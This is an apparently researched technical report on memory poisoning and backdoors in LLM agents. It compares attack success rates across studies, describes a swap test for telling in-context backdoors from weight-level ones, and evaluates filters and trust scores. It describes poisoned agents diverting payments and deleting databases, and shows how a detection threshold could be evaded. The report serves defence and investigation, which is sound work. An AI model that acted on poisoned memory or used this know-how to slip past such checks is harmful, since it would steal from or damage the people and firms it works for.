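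The first step matters because changing one component can change the result. Pulipaka and colleagues replayed the same conversations through five small models that decide what to remember. Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the false fact in 24% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 64%. The retrieval method mattered even more. Some false facts were meant to influence the agent's actions. When a later request was unrelated to such a fact, embedding search still retrieved it in at least 98% of tests, while a model that selected memories rarely did.

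The fourth step needs requests without the trigger because a backdoor should stay inactive on them. *MemVenom* (2026) describes an attack on web agents whose memories include images. The memory system retrieved the poison consistently when the trigger was present and rarely when it was absent. An older attack, adapted for comparison, also made the system retrieve poison more often when the trigger was absent. A test with only triggered requests would miss this difference.

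Testing models only in conversation can misidentify which is safest for agent tasks. In experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, a retrieved false fact influenced GPT-5.4 in 42% of related conversations, the lowest rate of six models, but in 83% of related agent tasks, the second highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate for agent tasks, at 60%, but its rate for conversations was 69%.

These counts include actions that the agent attempted but didn't complete. The firm should likewise count an attempted payment to the wrong account even if the harness blocks it. It should record the block separately, because attempts measure the model's behaviour while blocks measure how well the permissions work.

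### What a single success rate hides

*MemoryDojo* applies a similar procedure to five memory systems. An agent carries out a series of tasks, each in a new session, in office work, travel, banking or the messaging service Slack. The poison arrives in a tool result during the first session. In banking, the attacker wants the agent to make a small money transfer, so the researchers check for that tool call. The poison has no secret trigger, so the benchmark measures how often a planted instruction affects later work, not how well a backdoor stays hidden.

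In the main test, the agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, and another model had repeatedly rewritten the poison to suit each memory system. A-MEM, one of the five, stores each session as a note and links it to related notes. Its result breaks down as follows:

$$
\underbrace{93.4\%}_{\text{poison retrieved}} \times \underbrace{47.1\%}_{\text{acted on, once retrieved}} = \underbrace{44.0\%}_{\text{later tasks affected}}
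$$

The last column of the table shows the share of runs in which the agent performed the attacker's action in at least one later task.

| Memory system | Poison stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on, once retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 100.0% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
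| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Multiplying by the first column as well would count storage failures twice, because the retrieval rate already includes runs in which the poison never reached the store. For Mem0, this mistake would give 16% instead of 21%.

A-MEM and Letta have similar rates of affected tasks for different reasons. A-MEM retrieved the poison in nearly every later task, and the agent acted on it in about half of them. Letta retrieved it less often, but the agent acted on it in 64% of the tasks where it was retrieved.

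Graphiti stored the poison in every run but returned it in only 31% of later tasks. Graphiti keeps a record of each session and also extracts short facts about how people and things are related, but its search returns only the facts. In one banking run with an earlier version of the poison, the stored record contained the full text, but the returned facts left it out. Memora can return the original records along with its facts, and it retrieved the poison in 93% of later tasks. Graphiti's low rate therefore depends on how it searches.

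With Mem0, the poison failed to reach the store in nearly a quarter of runs, possibly because the extraction step discarded it.

A firm that could lose a large sum in one transfer may care more about the share of affected runs than the share of affected tasks. With A-MEM, 71% of runs and 44% of tasks are affected.

A test that ends with the session in which the poison arrives would miss much of the danger. With Mem0, the agent performed the attacker's action in 10% of runs during that session and in 40% of runs later. The poison can also spread within memory. In 63% of the later tasks in which A-MEM retrieved poison, it retrieved poisoned entries that it had created or rewritten after the first session.

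### When the memory already holds a history

All those runs began with an empty memory. When the researchers inserted the poison halfway through each series instead, the share of later tasks affected fell from 46% to 7% with Letta and from 44% to 32% with A-MEM. With Mem0, it rose from 21% to 25%.

In another test, they loaded the memory with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation before the first task. These runs mixed all four kinds of work, so the table compares them with mixed runs that began with an empty memory.

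| Memory system | Retrieved, empty memory | Retrieved, 50 sessions | Later tasks affected, empty memory | Later tasks affected, 50 sessions | Runs affected, 50 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

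The history reduced the share of affected tasks with every system. But most of A-MEM's drop from 44.0% in the first test to 4.7% here comes from mixing the tasks rather than from the history. Each poison targeted one kind of task. In mixed runs with an empty memory, the agent using A-MEM acted on the poison in 22% of tasks of that kind and in 4% of the others.

Letta's zero is encouraging, but it comes from 124 runs. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives

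$$
(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}
$$

For 124 runs, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 2.4%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the runs reuse the same 31 series of tasks and so aren't independent. If the firm tries 30 triggered invoices and sees no theft, it can rule out only rates above about 10%.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found an even sharper drop when they repeated the MINJA attack on an agent that handles health records. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials when the memory was empty, but in about 7% when it held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient.

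The protection depended on how many records the system retrieved. In a version with four attack requests, retrieving ten records instead of three increased the success rate from 6% to 38%. The store started with six records and the attack added four, so retrieving ten probably returned the whole store. The experiment used one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the attack, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

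A full memory may offer little protection against an attack designed for it. In reported tests of the *MemPoison* attack, whose trigger survives rewriting, the system still precisely retrieved a single poisoned record hidden among 1,000 to 7,000 ordinary ones.

### Seven attacks in one framework

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the agents and tasks differ. Feng and colleagues ran seven attacks in one framework, BackdoorAgent, and grouped them by whether they enter through planning, memory or tools. The agents answered questions, wrote code, used websites or drove a simulated car.

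The abstract says that with GPT models, triggers persisted in 43.6% of planning attacks, 78.0% of memory attacks and 60.3% of tool attacks. The paper's results list the same numbers as average attack success rates, which measure how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, not how long a trigger lasted. The 78% and 60% cited earlier as evidence of persistence are therefore better read as success rates.

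The averages also leave out the web tasks, where the attacks on GPT-4o-mini almost always failed. Including those results would lower the memory figure from 78% to about 68%. The planning figure for GPT models comes from BadChain alone.

Success rates differ greatly from these averages depending on the model and task. AgentPoison succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 87% of coding tasks, 28% of question-answering tasks and no web tasks. It succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash in 87% of the same web tasks. DemonAgent, a tool attack, succeeded against GPT-5-mini in 4% of coding tasks and 83% of driving tasks.

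Task accuracy was a poor warning sign. With AgentPoison, Claude's coding agent performed the hidden action in 86.5% of triggered runs and passed the task check in 85.4% of them. It must have done both in at least 71.9% of the runs, even though the hidden actions in this test were destructive, such as deleting a database. Feng and colleagues measured accuracy on clean agents and on triggered runs, but they did not report a poisoned agent's accuracy on requests without the trigger, which is needed to judge whether a backdoor stays hidden.

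Their results for open models compare BadAgent, whose backdoor was originally trained into the weights, with six other attacks. The table gives average success rates across five models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen).

| Attack | Enters through | Coding | Question answering | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadAgent | Planning | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| BadChain | Planning | 18% | 15% | 95% |
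| PoisonedRAG | Memory | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| TrojanRAG | Memory | 49% | 40% | 65% |
| AgentPoison | Memory | 56% | 51% | 57% |
| AdvAgent | Tools | 47% | 58% | 85% |
| DemonAgent | Tools | 15% | 18% | 65% |

The comparison in the first row doesn't support the claim that backdoors in the weights are weaker than those in the context. BadAgent's success rate was at least 85% in the main experiments of its original paper. Feng and colleagues say they implemented every attack by altering the output of one component while the agent ran, and they describe no fine-tuning. Their version of BadAgent may therefore have put the trigger into the agent's plan and left the weights unchanged.

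Even testing a fine-tuned version of BadAgent would not settle the question, because its success would depend on the number of poisoned examples, as in Yang and colleagues' shopping experiment. The table supports the narrower conclusion that the version tested was much less effective than most of the other attacks on the same models and tasks.

Including BadAgent also distorts the comparison between model families. DeepSeek's average for planning attacks is 28%, compared with 44% for the GPT models, but only DeepSeek's figure includes BadAgent. With BadChain alone, DeepSeek's average would be about 42%.

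### Routes into memory and the filters that miss them

A tester choosing a realistic route into an agent's memory can start with the four that Dash and colleagues identify. The agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, or follow a standing policy in its system prompt to save whatever seems useful. It may also save a summary when the harness compacts a long session. Some agents can also save a completed task as a reusable procedure, called a skill.

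The paper's benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases, run on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Its "attack success rate" is the share of cases in which the poison reached memory, whether or not the agent ever acted on it. A second rate measures how often a stored entry then influenced a later session. The "Both" columns below give the product of the two rates.

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used, once stored | OpenClaw: both | Hermes: stored | Hermes: used, once stored | Hermes: both |
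|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Command that waits for the user to agree | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Claim repeated until compaction | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| False fact without a command | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| Forged record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| Harmful step in a new skill | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58% | 62% | 36% |

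The paper's overall attack success rate of about 50% overstates how often attacks changed the agent's later behaviour, especially for OpenClaw. Averaged over the attack types, the combined rate is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

Hermes was easier to poison than OpenClaw. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from their design. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, which helps it remember useful things but also makes it easier to poison. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

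Of these attacks, the forged record of a past success most resembles the invoice theft, and neither contains a command for a filter to catch. Dash and colleagues tested four defences designed for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, uses a 70-billion-parameter model to inspect incoming text. It caught 84% of the attacks that contained recognisable commands or similar patterns but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records, and it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text.

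Even after training on examples of memory poisoning, PIGuard, a smaller detector, missed more than half of the attacks. Its detection rate rose from 18% to 47% for attacks that looked ordinary but fell from 52% to 48% for more obvious ones, and its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 5%.

In some test cases, the poison arrived in a block labelled as external data, which the agent had instructions not to trust. A real agent would encounter the poison through its own tools, possibly without such a warning, so storage rates could be higher in practice.

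### Unrealistic attackers and old models

Many experiments insert the poison directly into the memory store. *MemForm* treats this as a stronger form of access than influencing the experiences from which an agent forms its memories. Such a test overstates the overall risk because it skips the stage in which the agent saves the memory, but it can still be useful for studying the later stages. Pulipaka and colleagues measured those stages separately because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had saved too few false facts meant to change its actions for a reliable estimate.

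A weak attack causes the opposite error, because a low success rate may show only that the tester wrote the attack poorly. When Pulipaka and colleagues hid a false fact about the user's preferences or beliefs in a fake review at the end of a document, GPT-5.5 saved it in 4.2% of cases. After they refined the wording by trial and error, it saved the fact in 99.8%. In *MemoryDojo*'s tests of Letta, refinement raised the share of later tasks affected from 15% to 46%, mostly because the agent followed the retrieved poison more often.

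Results for old models can overstate or understate how easily newer ones are poisoned. GPT-4o-mini, which Sunil and colleagues used, is several generations old, and the models in BackdoorAgent date from 2025 or earlier. In *MemoryDojo*, replacing GPT-5.4-mini with the newer GPT-5.6-Luna lowered the share of later tasks affected from 49% to 30% with Memora, but raised it from 5% to 46% with Letta. The researchers had refined the poison against the newer model, which may explain part of the increase. If the firm changes the invoice agent's model, it should repeat the test with the same memory system and an attack refined against the new model.

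## Telling an in-context backdoor from a weight-level backdoor

Suppose the invoice agent has paid a genuine invoice to an account the supplier has never used. The log contains a request with an odd word, followed by a payment call with the right supplier and amount but the wrong account number. The firm needs to know whether the cause is in the text the agent read or in the model, because that determines whether to clear the memory or replace the model, and the wrong fix would leave the backdoor in place.

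### Why one log fits several causes

False payment records in the session or the memory could have linked the odd word to the account. Someone could have trained the same link into the weights. A supplier's PDF could also have contained a one-off instruction to use that account, in which case the odd word is a coincidence. In all three cases the model outputs the same payment call, and the harness runs it. Matsuoka also notes that these attacks can produce the same record of tool calls but need different evidence to identify and different repairs. The model could also have made an ordinary mistake.

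A complete log would also contain the false records or the text of the PDF. But suspicious text in the log may not have caused the payment, since a model with a backdoor in its weights can also come across a strange record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an agent's history should test the claim by restoring the agent to the same point, changing only the history, and letting it continue.

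Reading the log alone can lead to the wrong conclusion. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) uploaded fake company policy documents to a memory shared by three agents, which led the agents to put customer or patient identifiers into reports where privacy rules prohibit them. The researchers then ran three automated methods for finding the cause of a failure on 64 such cases. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model, which is the result the abstract reports. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third gave an ambiguous answer in every case.

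Ahad and colleagues also give a proof that no audit of the model can tell a poisoned memory from a misaligned model. The proof makes the strong assumption that nothing in the log distinguishes the planted document from harmless text. In 59 of 65 cases, the agent's written reasoning cited the document as its authority, so anyone who read it would have had a good clue to the cause. An investigator can also change the memory and run the agent again, which gives information that no log contains.

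### The swap test

The swap test replays the triggering request with each combination of two contexts and two sets of weights. The suspect context is the one the agent had when it made the payment. The clean context has the same instructions, tools and request, but its history contains only records the firm has verified. The reference weights come from a trusted copy of the model. If the firm downloaded a version that a third party had fine-tuned, the best reference is the original developer's release.

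The payment tool should only log calls during the test. The counts below are invented. They show how many of 50 runs in each cell paid the wrong account.

| | Suspect context | Clean context |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspect weights** | 42 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| **Reference weights** | 37 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Here the wrong payments follow the context, whichever weights the agent uses, so the context is sufficient to cause them. Other causes would give other patterns:

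| Pattern | Suspect weights, suspect context | Suspect weights, clean context | Reference weights, suspect context | Reference weights, clean context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context sufficient | 42 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| Weights sufficient | 45 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Both needed | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either sufficient | 46 | 44 | 38 | 0 |
| Neither needed | 44 | 45 | 43 | 44 |
| Not reproduced | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

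If the suspect context is sufficient to divert payments, the cause is in the text, but it could be an in-context backdoor or a plain injected instruction. The firm can tell which by removing the odd word from the request and replaying it with the same context. A plain instruction should still divert payments, but a backdoor should stay inactive without its trigger.

If the suspect model pays the wrong account even when its context is clean, this points to a weight-level backdoor, provided that it and the comparison model ran with the same trusted chat template. The model in Kandpal and colleagues' experiments similarly followed its hidden rule while reading clean demonstrations. If the investigator swaps the whole downloaded package at once, a doctored template will look like a backdoor in the weights.

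**If the misbehavior needs both the suspect model and the suspect context**, the result is hardest to interpret. The rule may be in the weights and its trigger in the context, as with the shopping agent whose trigger arrived in a tool result. Or the rule may be in the context, and the reference model may not follow it. Matsuoka also describes a hybrid attack, in which the weights contain a tendency too weak to cause the behavior without added text in the context. To distinguish these cases, the firm can try other reference models and put parts of the suspect context back one at a time. If one word in a PDF is enough to make the suspect model misdirect the payment, the rule is probably in the weights. If the false payment records must also be present, the rule is more likely to be in the context.

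If the context and the weights can each cause the wrong payment on their own, there may be two separate backdoors, but one could also have produced the other. For example, a model with a backdoor in its weights may have made several wrong payments earlier in the session. Those payments are now in the history as real, successful precedents, and a reference model given that history may imitate them. Replaying the earliest wrong payment with only the history that came before it would help to separate the two explanations.

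If the behavior requires neither the suspect memory nor the suspect weights, the cause is something all four cells share, such as an instruction in the request itself or a supplier file the attacker has altered. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that cleaning an agent's history does not undo changes an error has already made to the world, so the firm has to restore its files as well as the context.

**Not reproduced.** The payment may have been a rare mistake, or the replay may lack something that was present at the time.

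In the "both needed" case, either cleaning the context or replacing the weights stops the wrong payments, so an investigator who tries only one change can easily conclude that the part they changed is the whole cause.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes this problem for two steps that cause a failure only together. His open-source tool can edit the history at a chosen step or switch to another model from that step on, which are the two changes the swap test needs. He used small simulated cases with known causes to test its methods for assigning blame, which is weaker evidence than a test on real incidents.

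The replay should also start before the model has produced anything in response to the triggering request. Suppose the agent wrote the wrong account number in its reasoning and made the payment on the next pass. If the replay starts between those two passes, a clean model will probably use the number it finds in the context, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the backdoor is in the context.

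### What 50 runs can show

A zero in one cell does not prove that the true rate is zero. By the calculation used earlier for Letta, the suspect weights could still misdirect up to about 6% of triggered payments when the context is clean. At that rate, an attacker sending one triggered invoice a week would succeed about three times a year. To rule out rates above 1%, a firm needs about 300 runs without a wrong payment.

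With 50 runs per cell, chance could easily explain a small difference, such as 42 wrong payments versus 37, but not one as large as 42 versus 0.

These limits apply only when the trigger is present. Replaying 50 ordinary invoices without the odd word can't rule out a backdoor in either the context or the weights, because a backdoored agent should pay those correctly too. The firm may also be wrong about the trigger, so it should first replay the request exactly as it arrived, with the same date and the same list of connected tools, since either could be the real trigger.

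### Problems with replaying an incident

The suspect context may no longer exist. The harness may have replaced the false records with a summary, or the memory system may have rewritten them since the payment. The firm can rebuild part of the context from backups and the payment tool's own records. But if the agent makes no wrong payments with the rebuilt context, that may only be because the false records are missing from it.

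Matsuoka recommends preserving logs that the agent does not control and recording hashes of the model, adapters, chat template, start-up prompts, skills, tool descriptions and memory. A hash is a short fingerprint that shows whether a file has changed. The file cannot be recovered from its hash, so the firm should also copy the full memory before anyone clears it.

Even a complete copy of the context may not reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states partway through simulated tasks in which a fixed program, not a language model, made the decisions and tools sometimes failed at random. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20% of the time. Yet five restored copies always agreed with one another. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and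 restoring it removed the differences.

Replays that agree with one another may therefore still differ from the incident. But the final result of the task never changed in this experiment, so the experiment doesn't show how often such differences would alter a payment.

Cleaning the context can also remove a trigger by accident. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor in the weights that activates when the input exceeds a certain length. If the firm deletes half the history to clean the context, the input may become too short to activate such a backdoor, and the firm would see the "both needed" pattern. Replacing the deleted records with harmless ones of the same length avoids this.

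If the model is hosted, the firm cannot load other weights into the provider's service. It can still run the model with the suspect context and with a clean one, if the provider still offers the same version. If the wrong payments stop with the clean context, the suspect context was necessary, but the weights may still contain a rule that it triggered. The firm's only option for reference weights is a different model, which will differ from the suspect model in many ways besides a possible backdoor.

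Hosted models also vary from run to run, so investigators need repeated runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a hosted model, and none of four comparable calls reproduced the earlier output, while all 34 did on a system they controlled. The hosted sample is tiny, but Shah notes that hosted models can vary even when they always choose their most likely output. Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes 64 replays of the moment when Alibaba's Qwen model attempted an upload to a server in Beijing, which had made many people wonder about a backdoor.

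The poison may also fail on the reference model. In Feng and colleagues' web tests, AgentPoison failed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but usually worked with Gemini 3 Flash. An investigator who used Claude as the reference could wrongly conclude that the suspect weights were necessary for the attack. The effect of Ahad and colleagues' planted policies varied less between models. Across five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, the policies raised the average rate of prohibited output by 51 to 69 percentage points.

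The firm can check a reference model by giving it a context that the firm has poisoned with a similar rule. If the model ignores that rule too, its zero in the swap test is little evidence of whether the suspect context is poisoned.

### The two kinds of backdoor compared

The last column of the table separates what researchers have tested from what follows by argument.

| | In-context backdoor | Weight-level backdoor | Basis |
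|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to get text into the session or memory | Influence over the training data, or over the model's files before the firm installs them | Experiments |
| Cost | Sometimes one document or a few messages | From a cheap edit to hours of training | Experiments, but no direct comparison |
| Who is affected | Anyone whose agent reads the same session or memory | Anyone who runs that copy of the model or an affected derivative | Mostly argument |
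| How long it lasts | Until the text leaves the session or store | Until someone replaces the weights or retrains them effectively | Experiments |
| After a model upgrade | The text remains, and the new model may follow it more or less often | Ends, unless the new model derives from the poisoned one | Experiments for context, argument for weights |
| After clearing memory | Ends, unless the poison is elsewhere or something restores it | The rule remains, though a trigger stored in memory may disappear | Argument |
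| Evidence left | Readable text, if the logs or store survive | No readable rule in the weights, but poisoned examples if someone kept the training data | Experiments |
| Trigger | The attacker can change it by writing to the context again | Fixed until someone changes the weights again, but it can be a property such as length | Experiments for the kinds of trigger, argument for changing it |

**Access.** The attack by Ahad and colleagues required only permission to upload a document. For backdoors in the weights, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. After an incident, the firm can list who had each kind of access. If no outsider could have written to the invoice agent's context, a poisoned model becomes more likely.

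Past cases are a reason to check the context first. Matsuoka found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in a released model as of 5 August 2026, whereas Microsoft had found 31 companies trying to plant instructions in assistants' memories. But weight-level backdoors are hard to find, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that they are rare.

Poisoning a context was once clearly cheaper than putting a backdoor in the weights, but direct editing of the weights has reduced the difference. In *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026), two Anthropic models edited backdoors into five open models that read both images and text, at less than $30 per backdoor. The edited models moderate content or recognise text, so a backdoor that makes correct payment calls might cost more. The attacker also has to persuade someone to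 install the altered model, which the $30 does not cover.

Matsuoka points out that everyone who runs a backdoored model shares the same weakness, and that anyone who discovers the trigger can use it. An in-context backdoor usually affects fewer victims, but it affects more when the memory is shared. No experiment has measured how far either kind spreads among real firms.

**Duration.** A planted document can keep working without further action by the attacker. Ahad and colleagues tested 14 of their strongest documents on four models over 20 simulated sessions. The average share of safe output fell to 19% of its starting level by the fifth session and was still at that level in the twentieth. A backdoor in the weights can last as long as the model, although further training weakens some backdoors much more than others.

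After a model upgrade, the new model reads the same poisoned store as the old one. In *MemoryDojo*'s tests with four models, the ranking of the memory systems changed, but poison consistently affected a larger share of later tasks with A-MEM and Memora than with the other systems. Changing the agent framework may not help either. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack that still worked on agent frameworks and memory systems that the attacker had not optimised it for.

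Ahad and colleagues describe a firm that retrains its model after each incident, leaves the poisoned document in memory, and sees the problem return. The scenario is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining a model. They also write that field data shows 31 organisations in this cycle, but the figure comes from Microsoft's report, where the 31 companies are the ones that planted the instructions.

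The opposite mistake is to clear the memory when the rule is in the weights. If the memory contained the trigger, the wrong payments may stop and the firm may believe it has solved the problem, but the payments would start again when the trigger returned.

An investigator can sometimes trace a weight-level backdoor to its source. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested this on models fine-tuned with 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. Starting from a prompt that activated the backdoor, its method identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. The method requires both the training data and such a prompt. A firm that downloaded only the finished weights has no training data to search, but it may still have the agent's memory and logs, which it can search for an in-context backdoor.

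An attacker who can write to the memory can replace an unusual trigger word with another by adding new records, but the choice is limited to words that make the memory system retrieve those records. To change a trigger word trained into the weights, the attacker would have to get the firm to install another version of the model. But a weight-level trigger can also be a feature of the text that nobody would notice, such as its length.

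## Finding poisoned content in context and memory

A swap test can show that something in the invoice agent's context caused a wrong payment, but that context may hold hundreds of records. The firm still has to find the false ones, preferably before the agent acts on them. People can read an agent's memory, but they may not recognise a poisoned record.

### Why poisoned records are hard to recognise

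A false payment record has the same form as a genuine one, and only the bank's own records would reveal the difference. In the tests by Dash and colleagues, even the best filter missed more than half of the attacks that looked like ordinary facts or records. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar result from Agent Security Bench, where detectors built on language models missed 66% of poisoned memory entries.

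Some records are harmless on their own but harmful in combination. *MemPoison*, a July 2026 benchmark by Gao and colleagues, gives an example in which an attacker makes three statements on separate occasions: the firm can install its software in two places, the new one is faster, and the new one has a certain address. The address belongs to the attacker, but each statement looks plausible by itself. An agent has a reason to send software there only if it retrieves the statements together. The benchmark also includes single records that are openly false, and dormant records that matter only when a certain task comes up, such as a rule about who receives a copy of the month-end report.

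A record can also lose its source when the memory system summarises it. "An email said the supplier's bank details have changed" may become "the supplier's bank details have changed", without the words that would have prompted someone to check. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) studied agents that approve spending or grant access, and found that they responded to how confidently a memory was worded, not to where it came from.

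The delay between planting the poison and using it makes detection even harder. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the planting looks like a normal write and the use looks like a normal read, so no single session contains evidence of both.

Even a harmful record may not be evidence of an attack. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), users asked agents to skip confirmation during low-stakes coding chores. Memories of those sessions later led agents to act on high-stakes tasks without checking. The memories could be accurate accounts of what the users had wanted, but the agents applied them too widely. *MemForm* measured a similar pattern under attack. With poisoned memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept the expected behaviour on 99.4% of requests within the memory's scope, but on only 26.7% of requests outside it. A tester who tried only requests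 within that scope would have found almost nothing wrong.

### Filters that act before a record is stored

Zhang and colleagues tested three filters against MemMorph, the attack whose three innocent-looking records steer an agent towards a risky tool:

- A perplexity filter rejects text that a small language model, GPT-2, finds unusually hard to predict.
- A trained classifier looks for harmful content. Its training data covered harmful prompts in general and included none of the attacks in the test.
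- An auditor, GPT-4o-mini, reads each record and judges whether someone wrote it to influence the agent's choice of tool.

The researchers adjusted each filter so that it rejected at most 5% of 300 honest records.

| Filter | Honest records rejected | Tasks where the agent retrieved poison | Tasks where it chose the risky tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 93.8% | 78.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
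| Classifier | 3.9% | 84.5% | 69.8% |
| Auditor | 4.3% | 72.3% | 54.9% |

The perplexity filter worked much better against GCG, an older attack that adds computer-optimised strings to the text. With the filter on, GCG succeeded in only 12.4% of tasks. MemMorph had an advantage against the filter because its search discards wording to which GPT-2 assigns too low a probability, and the filter also used GPT-2. The search did not screen wording against the auditor in this way, yet with the auditor on, the agent still chose the risky tool in more than half of the tasks.

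Even at a low rate, false alarms can outnumber the poisoned records. At 4.3%, the auditor rejects about 13 of the 300 honest records, while the attack uses only three records. In a store of 10,000 records, it would reject about 430 honest ones, which the firm would have to review or lose.

Gao and colleagues compared more defences, using ten models and three memory designs. The table shows how often the agent gave the attacker's answer.

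| Defence | One false record | Several records that work together | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% |
| Novelty filter | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Model-based judge | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Consistency check | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Source weighting | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Novelty, consistency and source weighting combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

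The perplexity filter barely reduced the attacks, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks from 94% to 61%. Legitimate technical records, such as web addresses and configuration values, look statistically unusual, while poisoned text is often fluent.

Of the individual defences, the consistency check did best against single false records. It compares a new record with each trusted record and calculates a risk score:

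$$
r = \min(1,\; 0.45\,a + 0.35\,s + 0.20\,u)
$$

Here *a* is the overlap in wording, from 0 to 1. The term *s* is 1 if the two records disagree on something like an email or web address, and *u* is 1 if the new record uses words such as "replace" or "switch". The check rejects the record if its highest score exceeds 0.58.

Suppose the firm adapts this check to compare account numbers. A false note that a supplier has changed banks might have an overlap of 0.6 with a trusted record. Its score would be 0.27 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.82, so the check would reject it. A false payment record doesn't need any update words, so with an overlap of 0.5 it would score 0.575 and pass. A fragment that names no conflicting account and contains no update words can score at most 0.45, so it always passes. This helps explain why the check was weaker against records that work together.

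An attacker who knew the formula could write records that stay below the threshold. Gao and colleagues tested every defence against the same fixed set of attacks, so their results don't show how well any of these defences would work against such an attacker.

The check would also reject an honest note about a change of bank, because that note would get the same score of 0.82. Gao and colleagues chose thresholds meant to keep 85% of clean memories, which implies losing about 15%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by less than one point with the consistency check, but this is little evidence about false alarms, because the check admitted the background records without testing them and there were no other records to reject. In a separate test where the agent needed a legitimate update to do its task, a control that rejected every new record blocked every attack, but the agent got only 2.2% of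 the tasks right.

All these filters check one new record at a time, although some compare it with what is already stored. *MIND* (2026) describes an alternative, sequential monitoring, in which a small language model evaluates requests cumulatively. This might catch attacks that change their requests gradually, as MINJA does, or that spread their poison over several conversations.

### Trust scores

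A filter can give each memory record a trust score between 0 and 1 and use the score again at retrieval. Sunil and colleagues built such a system for an agent that handles health records. The score depends on whether the agent's code is safe, relevant to the question and produces the right answer, and it drops if the text contains phrases typical of poisoning. Trust also declines as a memory record ages, and the system ignores those whose trust falls below a threshold.

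The researchers sent the agent 101 attack requests in each of two runs. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate records reached the memory filter. None scored above 0.4, and the filter rejected them all, including the benign ones. This kept the poison out but left the agent with no memory to use.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the filter accepted 82 of 151 candidate records, and 54 of the accepted records were poisoned. Every accepted record scored exactly 1.0, while the rejected ones scored between 0.28 and 0.40. Sunil and colleagues recommend calibrating the thresholds, but no threshold could have separated the 54 poisoned records from the other 28, because they all had the same score.

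If each attack request produced one candidate in the Gemini run, the filter rejected 47 of 101 poisoned records (47%) and 22 of 50 honest ones (44%), so it barely distinguished between them. Sunil and colleagues conclude that it worked as a "confidence filter", because well-phrased attacks made the model sure of its answers. The system could also compare the agent's answers with known correct ones, an advantage that a working agent lacks.

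### Comparing memories with one another

A-MemGuard waits until the agent retrieves a group of memories, then looks for any that lead to a different conclusion from the rest. Wei and colleagues describe the process as follows:

1. The agent retrieves several memories for a request.
2. The model takes each memory separately and explains what it implies for the request. The system reduces each explanation to a chain of facts and relations.
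3. The system measures how far each chain differs from the others and drops the memories whose chains differ too much.
4. It saves the rejected chains as "lessons". If the agent's next plan resembles one of them, the model has to reconsider the plan before acting.

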